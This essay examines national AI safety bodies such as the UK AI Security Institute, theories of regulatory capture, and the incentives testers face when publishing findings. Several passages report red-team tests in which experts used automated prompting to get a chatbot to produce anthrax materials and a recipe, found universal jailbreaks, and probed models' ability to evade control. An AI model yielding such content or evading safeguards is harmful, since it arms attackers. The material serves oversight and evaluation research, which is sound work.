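# Regulatory Capture and the Long-Term Credibility of National AI Safety Bodies

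## What are national AI safety bodies, and what does credibility mean for them?

A national AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI systems or oversees their risks, whether or not it has legal powers. The first appeared in November 2023, when the UK and the US announced AI safety institutes around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Within a year, seven jurisdictions had similar bodies, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). More have followed since. These bodies deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

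Most national AI safety bodies can test a model before release only if the company that built it agrees. They recruit from the same small pool of specialists as AI companies but pay much less, and they answer to governments whose priorities change. Regulators of older industries have faced similar pressures. One possible result is what scholars call regulatory capture, in which public oversight is steadily diverted from the public interest to the interest of the regulated industry. Capture is only one way a safety body could lose credibility over time.

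### What the bodies do

Most of the work centres on evaluation, which means running an AI system through set tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, especially where misuse could cause mass harm. Araujo and colleagues found that evaluation was central to the British, American and Japanese institutes, and sorted the institutes' activities into research, standards and cooperation.

Much of the research is on how to test AI, because the methods are new. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The institute says it also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Standards work ranges from voluntary procedures in Japan and the US to the EU AI Office's role in binding rules for companies. The bodies also cooperate internationally. UK AISI coordinates an international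 network of testing bodies and has agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

All of this work involves advising government. In Britain the link has been direct, as UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026.

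### How a test before release proceeds

Neither the British nor the American body can require a developer to submit a model for pre-deployment testing, which is testing by an outside body before release. Developers choose whether to give the testers access to an unreleased version under a voluntary agreement. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to get access.

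The testers then choose which risks to probe. UK AISI's list includes cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of human behaviour, and a model's ability to evade control. Some tests measure capability. In spring 2026 the institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It found that the models could finish the attack much sooner than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours.

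Other tests measure safeguards, the training and filters that should make a model refuse dangerous requests. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes four UK AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after the experts ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers pass such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

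How much the public learns from these bodies' work varies. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Some results appear in a system card, the developer's own account of a model's risks and tests. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but none credited to the US centre. Other results are published only in aggregate. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report pooled evaluations of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so it is more useful for understanding the direction of the field than for judging any one company's product. Much of the research is shared only with certain government agencies and companies.

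The procedure has two limits that skill can't overcome. First, UK AISI's researchers get no information about how developers trained the leading models. Second, a bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act. Transformer makes this criticism of the US centre, and UK AISI has no regulatory power either, although it passes its findings to agencies with more authority.

### The main bodies, their money and their staff

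The table covers eleven jurisdictions. The entries for the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada and France come from Araujo and colleagues and describe the position in October 2024. The entries for India and Australia come from the New York Times report, which does little more than mention those two countries. A dash means that none of the works named in this section supplies the fact, not that the body lacks money, staff or powers.

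| Jurisdiction and body | Start | Parent | Legal powers | Latest budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | None | £66m a year; a further £120m announced October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff |
| US: CAISSI | November 2023 | Commerce Department | None | $10m a year; about $15m with a loan | About a dozen in 2024; perhaps 30 in 2026 |
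| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Regulates under the EU AI Act | €46.5m to set up | — |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None | Unclear in 2024 | — |
| South Korea | — | — | — | — | — |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Safety role since 2024 | — | — | $37m to set up, 2022 | — |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | — | — | C$50m, period not stated | — |
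| France: AI Evaluation Center | By October 2024 | — | — | Unclear in 2024 | — |
| India | By May 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| Australia: AI security centre | 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| China: AI Safety Network | By September 2024 | Little government involvement in 2024 | — | — | — |

China's place in the table is doubtful. The New York Times counts it among the countries with a similar institute, but Araujo and colleagues found few government links in the Chinese network and little sign that it does its own work.

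The US centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and since autumn 2026 has been called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million because it adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The lower figure is the better guide to long-term funding because the loan is not recurring.

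UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. That is almost nine times the American appropriation and almost six times the total with the loan. So Transformer's "almost six times" and the "about one-eighth" in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describe much the same gap. Mint's *AI oversight* also reports £240 million granted in 2025, alongside the annual budget, and the New York Times reports £360 million of government backing, but neither is a yearly figure.

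The British institute's budget is about to rise. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards, and the Budget of 28 October confirmed it. The announcement gives no period for the spending. The money would nearly triple the institute's budget if it were spent in one year, but over four years it would add £30 million a year, less than half the present budget. A bill before the US Congress would give the US centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

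Headcounts are less precise. The New York Times reports that UK AISI has "roughly 100 employees", but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its total is probably higher. The US centre had around a dozen people in 2024. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre, which would put the US centre at about thirty if the comparison covers only technical staff. This is only an estimate, and the Associated Press has since reported departures.

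### What credibility consists of, and who judges it

Credibility here means outsiders' well-founded belief that a body is competent, reports what it finds, and will continue to do so. The belief must be well-founded because outsiders can trust a body more or less than it deserves.

Competence is the easiest part of credibility to check from outside. If a body's testers keep finding flaws that the developer's own staff missed, they are competent. Honest reporting is harder to check, because outsiders see only what the body releases and cannot tell a suppressed finding from one that never existed. A body can also have good reasons to withhold details, such as prompts that get a model to help with producing anthrax. Durability, the expectation that competence and honesty will last, cannot yet be observed in bodies that are three years old. Outsiders have to guess at it from a body's budget,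 its legal basis and how it came through its last change of government.

A body can quickly lose some of these qualities while keeping others, as the US centre did in 2026. Transformer describes it as a small office with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and it kept testing frontier models through the first half of the year. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The Associated Press reported that it still had no permanent head by November. Its testers may be as good as before, but outsiders have lost their main way to check.

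Different audiences also want different things. A developer wants testers who find real flaws and keep its secrets. Ministers want useful advice in time to act on it. Other governments want results they can rely on without repeating the tests, and the public wants to know that the body would speak up if a product were dangerous. A body can satisfy some of these audiences at the expense of others, most obviously when it reassures a developer by keeping its findings from the public.

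The usual evidence of UK AISI's standing therefore needs careful interpretation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, treats the institute's early access to Mythos as a measure of how much others trust it. Anthropic's decision to grant access shows that one developer valued the institute's skill and trusted its discretion. But a developer would be at least as willing to give access to a body that had grown too friendly to publish bad news, so access alone cannot show that the institute is honest with the public.

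Publication is better evidence, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists building trust among the reasons for releasing the institute's findings. But when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute, it waited almost two months for a reply and was then offered a date during a recess, when its members were away. One mishandled invitation proves little, though the institute's work is largely private, and a committee of elected members provides about the closest scrutiny of it that the public can get.

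### Four threats

Industry capture mainly endangers honest reporting, and it can happen without bribes. A body that needs a company's consent to see its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, and staff who came from the industry may share its view of which risks are serious. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though it has been useful, might affect their impartiality.

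Political control is the direction of a body's work, staff or publications by elected officials or their appointees. A minister may properly decide to fund work on cyber attacks before work on other risks, but altering a result to suit the government is improper. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reports that staff at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be muted in deference to the tech industry, in which case political control would have the same effect as capture. The arrangement could also bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, as others expect.

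A safety body can lose staff without anyone intending to harm it. UK AISI pays at most £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, and some of its staff turned down packages worth millions. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warns in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise their departments at random. Others leave for personal reasons, as Jade Leung did when she gave up her full-time post, though she stays on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In an organisation of this size, a handful of such departures can remove a whole area of expertise.

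A safety body's tests can also go out of date. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) booking a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct, so they miss serious mistakes the agent makes along the way. A body that kept using such a test would issue misleading reports even if it were honest and independent.

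A remedy for one of these threats can worsen another, so it helps to consider them separately. Hiring from AI companies keeps a body's tests current and its posts filled, but it also brings in the industry's outlook. Distance from ministers protects a body's findings from interference, but it may also leave the body without the political backing it needs when a powerful company refuses to cooperate.

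### Why five to twenty years

Over one or two years, it makes sense to judge a safety body by the quality of its tests. Over five to twenty years, small yearly risks to the body itself also matter because they add up. If a body has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure from which it does not recover, such as the loss of its best team or a purge of its leadership, and the years are independent, it has a 77 per cent chance of surviving five years (0.95 to the fifth power) and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. At 2 per cent a year, the figures are 90 and 67 per cent. Nobody has measured the true rate, and real dangers cluster around elections and scandals, but a risk that is hard to notice in any single year can still determine whether a body survives two decades.

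The conditions of the founding years will not hold either. UK AISI has worked under three prime ministers in less than three years. Rishi Sunak created it and took a personal interest in it, Keir Starmer succeeded him, and Andy Burnham's government is moving it to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Over the next twenty years, Britain will hold at least four general elections and the United States five presidential elections. The technology changes even faster. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, says twelve months is equivalent to three generations of frontier models. At that pace, a body would have to renew its tests about fifteen times in five years.

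A body that lasts may also grow stronger by gaining a secure budget, a place in law and a reputation that deters ministers from interfering. UK AISI's funding has so far gone up. But a young body has attentive patrons, staff who joined out of conviction and critics who are still watching, which all make capture less likely in the first years than later. A clean record in 2026 is good evidence that UK AISI's staff can do the work, but much weaker evidence of how their successors would treat an awkward finding in 2040.

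## What is regulatory capture, and how could it be detected?

People suspected that regulators soften with age before there was any theory of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would see things more as the railways did as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that the letter shows only that one interested lawyer predicted capture. Much of the later literature has the same weakness, in that it explains well why a regulator might be captured but is much less help in showing that one has been.

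### Why regulators give way

The political scientist Marver Bernstein expanded Olney's prediction into a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). A commission forms after a long public campaign. In its youth it is zealous but inexperienced, and the companies it regulates are better prepared. Then the public loses interest, and the commission comes to depend on the industry to provide information and not cause trouble. In old age it protects the companies it was meant to regulate. Bernstein generalised from a small number of American commissions, so other regulators may not follow this pattern.

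In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry gets from politicians in exchange for votes and money, often from the start, so he didn't think capture had much to do with a regulator's age. His examples included licences that kept newcomers out of certain occupations. Industries prevail over the public because of what Engstrom (2013) calls asymmetric stakes. Suppose that each year a rule costs ten million households £1 each and brings five companies £2 million each. The totals are equal, but all five companies will hire lobbyists, while hardly any households will even write a letter.

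Sam Peltzman corrected Stigler in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Politicians need support from consumers as well as companies, so they don't give an industry everything it wants. In Peltzman's model, an official who sets a price raises it only until the next penny would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain among producers. The price ends up between the competitive and monopoly levels. Capture is therefore usually partial, and it shrinks when the losers start to notice.

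None of this requires officials to believe what the industry tells them, but in James Kwak's account of cultural capture (2013), they do. To explain the failures of financial regulators before the crisis of 2007–2009, Kwak, a legal scholar, argued that regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. This can happen without anyone offering them anything. They may not notice it, so asking officials whether they feel independent won't show whether they have been captured.

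Stigler was thinking of industries that wanted more regulation, because rules on prices and entry protected them from competitors. A safety body without legal powers cannot issue such rules, so the more likely danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies make oversight weaker than lawmakers intended or the public interest requires.

### What it costs to buy silence

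Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled the problem of keeping an official honest when a company can reward silence. A legislature relies on an agency to find out something that the company knows about itself, such as how low its costs really are. The agency sometimes finds proof. It can't forge proof, but it can hide it, and then the company keeps the profit that disclosure would have cost it. The company may share that profit with the official through a favour or a future job. To prevent this, the legislature has to make reporting worthwhile:

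R ≥ G / k

R is the official's reward for reporting, G is the company's gain from silence, and k is the amount the company must spend to give the official £1 of benefit. k is greater than 1 because bribery is illegal and disguised favours are clumsy. The table uses invented figures to show how the necessary reward changes.

| Company's gain from silence (G) | Reward needed if k = 2 | Reward needed if k = 10 |
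|---|---|---|
| £1m | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| £10m | £5m | £1m |
| £100m | £50m | £10m |
| £1bn | £500m | £100m |

The reward for reporting a flaw has to grow in proportion to the company's gain, and public pay can't do that. Even if a tester on UK AISI's top ordinary salary of £145,000 received an extra year's pay for reporting a serious flaw, the bonus would outweigh a gain of only up to £1.45 million if k is 10. To outweigh a gain of £100 million, k would have to be about 690.

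This calculation leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of prison, which keep most officials honest for far less money than the table suggests. The condition is still useful because it shows where a government can act. No government will pay its testers £50 million, so it has to raise k, for example by restricting the jobs that officials may take afterwards, or reduce G. Laffont and Tirole found that the organisational response to the threat of capture is to reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. A second independent tester would reduce those stakes. If there is an 80 per cent chance that another laboratory will find and publish the same flaw, silence that was worth £100 million to the developer is worth only £20 million.

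R can also collapse. A tester's reward for finding a flaw is mostly professional, such as a published result, recognition in the field, or perhaps a promotion. The US administration's ban on publication took away much of that reward. With R close to zero, even a small G is enough to violate the condition, though the ban isn't evidence of collusion.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group also has more power when it benefits from an uninformed legislature than when it benefits from an informed one. An AI developer with an embarrassing test result is therefore in a stronger position than members of the public who would want to know about it.

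### A standard of proof

A motive for capture is not evidence of it. Carpenter and Moss complain that economists have too often looked at who gained from a rule and concluded that the winners must have bought it. Almost any public decision benefits someone, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They would ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

- a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the regulator ought to do that is precise enough for someone to show it is wrong;
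- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest;
- evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is strict, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air routes, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove.

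They also grade capture by severity. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulator or replaced it entirely. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators.

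The distinction matters for testing bodies. A body that was lenient with a few developers could still be worth having, because developers would keep fixing the flaws it privately reported to them. It would be worse than having no body at all if its reassurance led ministers, customers or other testers to stop looking for flaws.

### What there is to capture in a testing body

A body that cannot approve products or fine companies has no licensing decisions or penalties for anyone to influence, but it still decides which tests to run, how to word its reports, and whether to stay silent. Developers have reason to care about all of these decisions.

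Suppose that by 2030 UK AISI has stopped testing for manipulation, one of the risks now on its list, and critics suspect capture. To make their case, they would need a public statement of why each risk was on the list, to show what a faithful programme would look like, and several years of figures on the staff time spent on each risk. They would also need minutes or messages in which developers pressed for the change, because it could have an innocent explanation. A minister may have asked for more work on cyber attacks, or the body's only expert on manipulation may have left.

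Reports leave a better paper trail when developers comment on drafts. A developer can properly correct errors and ask testers to remove details that would help an attacker. It will rarely point out errors in its favor, so requests that all soften the report prove little about capture. It would be stronger evidence if the safety body regularly accepted such requests without proof, especially if it kept changing "the model produced a working method" to "the model showed some relevant knowledge". An auditor with both versions and the correspondence could detect this fairly quickly, but the public sees only the final version.

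When the body doesn't publish a result, outsiders have no text to compare. To work out which results are missing, they would need a register of every test the body had begun. If it had tested thirty models and reported on twelve, only someone with access to the unpublished results could tell whether the other eighteen models had done worst.

Requiring proof of intent also causes problems when testers stay silent. They may hold back a finding because they guess that a developer would dislike it, even though the developer has asked for nothing. Carpenter and Moss's standard would not count this as capture. They also require intent for cultural capture, which counts only if companies deliberately shaped the shared outlook for their own benefit and at the public's expense. The rule makes sense for a historian assigning blame, but someone deciding whether to trust a safety report mainly needs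 to know whether the body favours the industry, whatever the cause. Intent matters again when choosing a remedy, since stricter lobbying rules will do little about testers who admire the people they are testing.

ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, identifies two obstacles to detecting capture in any industry: a lack of metrics and a lack of qualified auditors who could apply them without bias. The lack of auditors is probably worse in AI, because many people qualified to judge an evaluation of a frontier model have worked for a developer or would like to.

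### What studies of AI policy have found

The most careful study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), relies on expert opinion. The lead author conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed people a table of channels through which companies might influence policy, invited additions, and asked which channels mattered most at the time. Two authors then coded the transcripts independently.

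| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing resources | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
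| Media capture | Influence through sponsored content, events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money, but also speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting formal processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all. They also disagreed about what regulation should achieve, naming 14 different goals. Only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview (15 of 17). This disagreement makes Carpenter and Moss's standard harder to meet, because it starts from an agreed or at least arguable account of the public interest.

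Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, and it is also the one that bears most directly on a testing body. They said that companies host workshops on which risks matter, promote their own safety policies as a template for regulation, and influence how others measure harm. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than the government. A body full of engineers can argue about those details better than a legislator's office can. But it may also be quicker to accept that a question is purely technical when the choice of measure has already decided a political issue.

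None of the interviewees suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry the way Kwak describes in finance. This is mildly reassuring, though in early 2024 the British and American institutes were only a few months old. Seven interviews did cover status, including the industry's habit of treating the people who build AI as the only ones who really understand its risks.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms of capture and applied it to 100 news articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between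 October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. A search had returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed to 683 and then 181 articles before sampling.

Two people coded each article separately. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and 64 of the 75 Reuters stories contained at least one.

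The apparent frequency of a mechanism in these totals depends heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' own pool but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The taxonomy is also very broad. It counts a company's disregard for existing law, including copyright breaches, as a mechanism of capture. A company that copies books without permission may be acting illegally, but no regulator has moved towards its interests as a result. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not quantify how much capture occurs, yet they conclude that it shows the "breadth and depth" of regulatory capture. The data support the narrower claim that news coverage of AI regulation often describes tactics that could lead to capture.

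Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, after the interviewer had shown people a list that included it. That count does not measure how often agenda-setting works. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already occurred. Coding press coverage misses whatever journalists never hear about, which probably includes tests that a safety body quietly dropped. Both methods can identify attempts at influence, but neither can show that a policy would have been different without them. Evidence about a particular safety body would have to come from its own records.

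### Do safety rules favour incumbents?

A 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* argued that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. One reason to think so is that the cost of compliance can weigh most heavily on small developers. Suppose that a compulsory safety assessment costs £5 million per model. It adds 0.5% to a development budget of £1 billion, but doubles a budget of £5 million. A large company might welcome such a rule, and would be joined by people who support it for the sake of safety. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

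In a related complaint about corporate power, AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the interest of governments and philanthropists in extreme risks tied governments more closely to the technology industry. It objects that the British and American institutes developed many validation standards with companies such as Scale AI, or adopted standards that such companies had set. This is evidence of contact between the institutes and the companies, but it would become evidence of capture if someone showed that the standards were weaker or narrower than they should have been and that the companies had wanted them that way.

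The fear that safety rules will protect large companies has less support among the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have the same expense. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some warnings about capture, because companies and investors have used them to oppose rules they disliked anyway.

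Even if a rule helps large companies, that may not be why it exists. Carpenter and Moss discuss American limits on workplace cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and he supposed that the cost of compliance was now keeping newcomers out. But inertia or public support could explain equally well why the rules stayed the same.

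The argument is even weaker for the British and American testing bodies, because they can't require anyone to be assessed. An established developer might still gain if official tests suited its own models or if a new company found it hard to get tested, but these advantages are much smaller than those a legal barrier would give it. The argument is stronger for the EU AI Office, which enforces rules.

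The main reply to these suspicions is that testers learn by dealing with developers. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives officials expertise and shows them what companies are doing. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that served the company.

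Contact with companies can protect a safety body or weaken it, depending on what the contact provides. Access to a model, its logs and details of its training narrows the knowledge gap that gives a company much of its power. Social contact teaches testers less and makes favours easier to offer, which lowers k in the collusion condition. One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues about dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as possible. A safety body can turn down the dinners and still ask for the logs, but it will often be dealing with the same company over both.

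## Can a body report against companies whose consent it needs?

A developer that receives an unflattering report from UK AISI this year will decide next year whether to give the institute access to its new model. The testers can see this without anyone making a threat. Whether it deters them from publishing criticism depends on the terms of access and on how much they would lose by doing so, and the events of 2026 offer some evidence on both.

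### The terms of access

A voluntary access agreement can give testers a model and still leave them with little to report, so its details matter.

Developers often keep changing a model after testing ends. A new filter may fix a weakness the testers found, and further training may introduce new ones, so readers of a test report need to know which version it describes.

They also need to know which safeguards were running. A test with the safeguards on measures how well the product resists misuse, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole it. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, with OpenAI's filters against cyber attacks switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Outsiders can't switch off those filters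 in the public product, so this kind of test depends on the developer's cooperation.

Time with the model matters more than it used to. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, says the institute's experts took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. A universal jailbreak is a general way round a model's safety rules. Testers who have a model for a few days and several risks to cover may run out of time, and the developer can then truthfully report that the testers found nothing.

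Developers hear about problems before the public does, so that they can fix them first. Delaying publication makes sense because a description of a working attack helps attackers, but the delay needs an end date. Otherwise, the companies that take longest to fix problems can keep them from the public longest. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the maker has fixed it.

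Strict non-disclosure agreements bind UK AISI's staff, according to Mint. These agreements can protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but their wording also determines whether a tester may tell the public that a model failed. None of the works cited here establishes how long the institute's access usually lasts, or whether a developer may demand changes to a draft or block its publication. Outsiders would need to know these terms to interpret the institute's silence about a particular model.

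### How findings reach the public

UK AISI names the model in some of its findings, such as those on Mythos and Astra, but it combines others across models or leaves them to developers' system cards. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute publishes its findings so that others can address the risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). That is true of some findings, but the institute had been testing models for two years before it released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

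Pooled results do little harm to any one developer. DSIT's summary of the trends report acknowledges that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system in some way, and that protection varied between companies. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would want to know which had the weaker protection. Pooling lets the institute publish findings about models that it might otherwise have to withhold entirely, but it removes the comparison that would put the most pressure on a careless company.

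Nor is the developer's permission always enough, as the US administration's halt to its own centre's publications showed.

### What would a damaging report cost?

A simple model helps to show when it pays to publish. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that access to unreleased models is worth v a year to a safety body. Publishing a damaging finding brings a public benefit of B, measured in the same units, but there is a probability p that the body then loses access from next year onwards. The body values each year at d times the year before, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lost access costs it v × d next year, v × d² the year after, and so on, which adds up to v × d/(1−d). Publication pays if

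B > p × v × d/(1−d)

The table gives the right-hand side, which is the expected loss, when v is 10.

| Chance of losing access (p) | Expected loss if d = 0.9 | Expected loss if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A higher d makes silence more tempting for a safety body. The public benefit needed before a body will publish is nine times as large for one that cares about the distant future (d = 0.9) as for one that hardly looks beyond next year (d = 0.5). This is awkward for anyone who wants a safety body to last, since patience is otherwise a virtue in a permanent institution.

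British ministers value access to frontier models highly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's ability to test them before release "really, really unique", an advantage it shared only with the US, according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* (2026).

A legal right of access would lower p because a developer could no longer lawfully refuse, though it could still be slow and unhelpful. If a law cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, the patient body's expected loss would fall from 18 to 4.5. Having several willing developers would also help. A company that left alone would have to explain to its customers why its rivals still submitted their models, so it would be less likely to leave. The body would also lose less value if it did. If five developers each supplied a fifth of the value, the body would lose 2 a year instead of 10 when one left, and the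 expected loss would be 3.6 even if p stayed at 0.2.

So far the model has included no loss from silence. Suppose instead that a suppressed finding has a 10 per cent chance of coming out, and that the body would then lose public trust worth 25 a year. For the patient body, the expected loss from silence is 22.5 (0.1 × 25 × 9), which is more than the 18 it risks by publishing. It should then publish even a finding of no immediate use to anyone. Patience now gives the body more reason to publish, but only if there is a real chance that someone will discover its silence. A public register of the tests a body has begun would raise that chance.

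### What the institute has published

UK AISI staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. If each published gap carried a one-in-five chance of ending access, a body that published ten would have only an 11 per cent chance of keeping its access (0.8 to the tenth power). Three years on, the institute still has agreements with the major developers. Either the risk for each publication is well below one in five, or the institute has kept it low by choosing carefully what to publish.

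Its findings on the first Mythos model, in April 2026, were fairly safe to publish. Anthropic had already withheld the model from the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, so a government report that the model was powerful supported the company's own account. The subject also mattered to the public. A week after the announcement, two ministers warned business leaders in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

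The tests of two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were a harder case. UK AISI found ways past their safeguards before launch, and Anthropic then released the models. In the Lords debate that Westminster Brief records, one peer said that some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and described the government's advice to companies. She neither confirmed nor disputed the peer's account.

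A weakness found before launch doesn't prove that the launch was reckless, because testers find some way past every model's safeguards and a developer may fix or reduce a problem before release. But it was up to Anthropic to decide whether the model was safe enough to launch. A House of Commons committee later heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, 2026). In an October speech, Narayan could only ask companies not to release systems they could not adequately control (Tech.eu, *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, 2026).

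*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates AI oversight arrangements against criteria from political theory. One of them, accountability, requires that somebody can observe a company's conduct, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. UK AISI can observe much of that conduct but can't impose consequences. This also weakens the case for publishing, because a finding that obliges nobody to act usually has a smaller public benefit. Voluntary testing can therefore discourage candour in two ways, by raising p and by lowering B.

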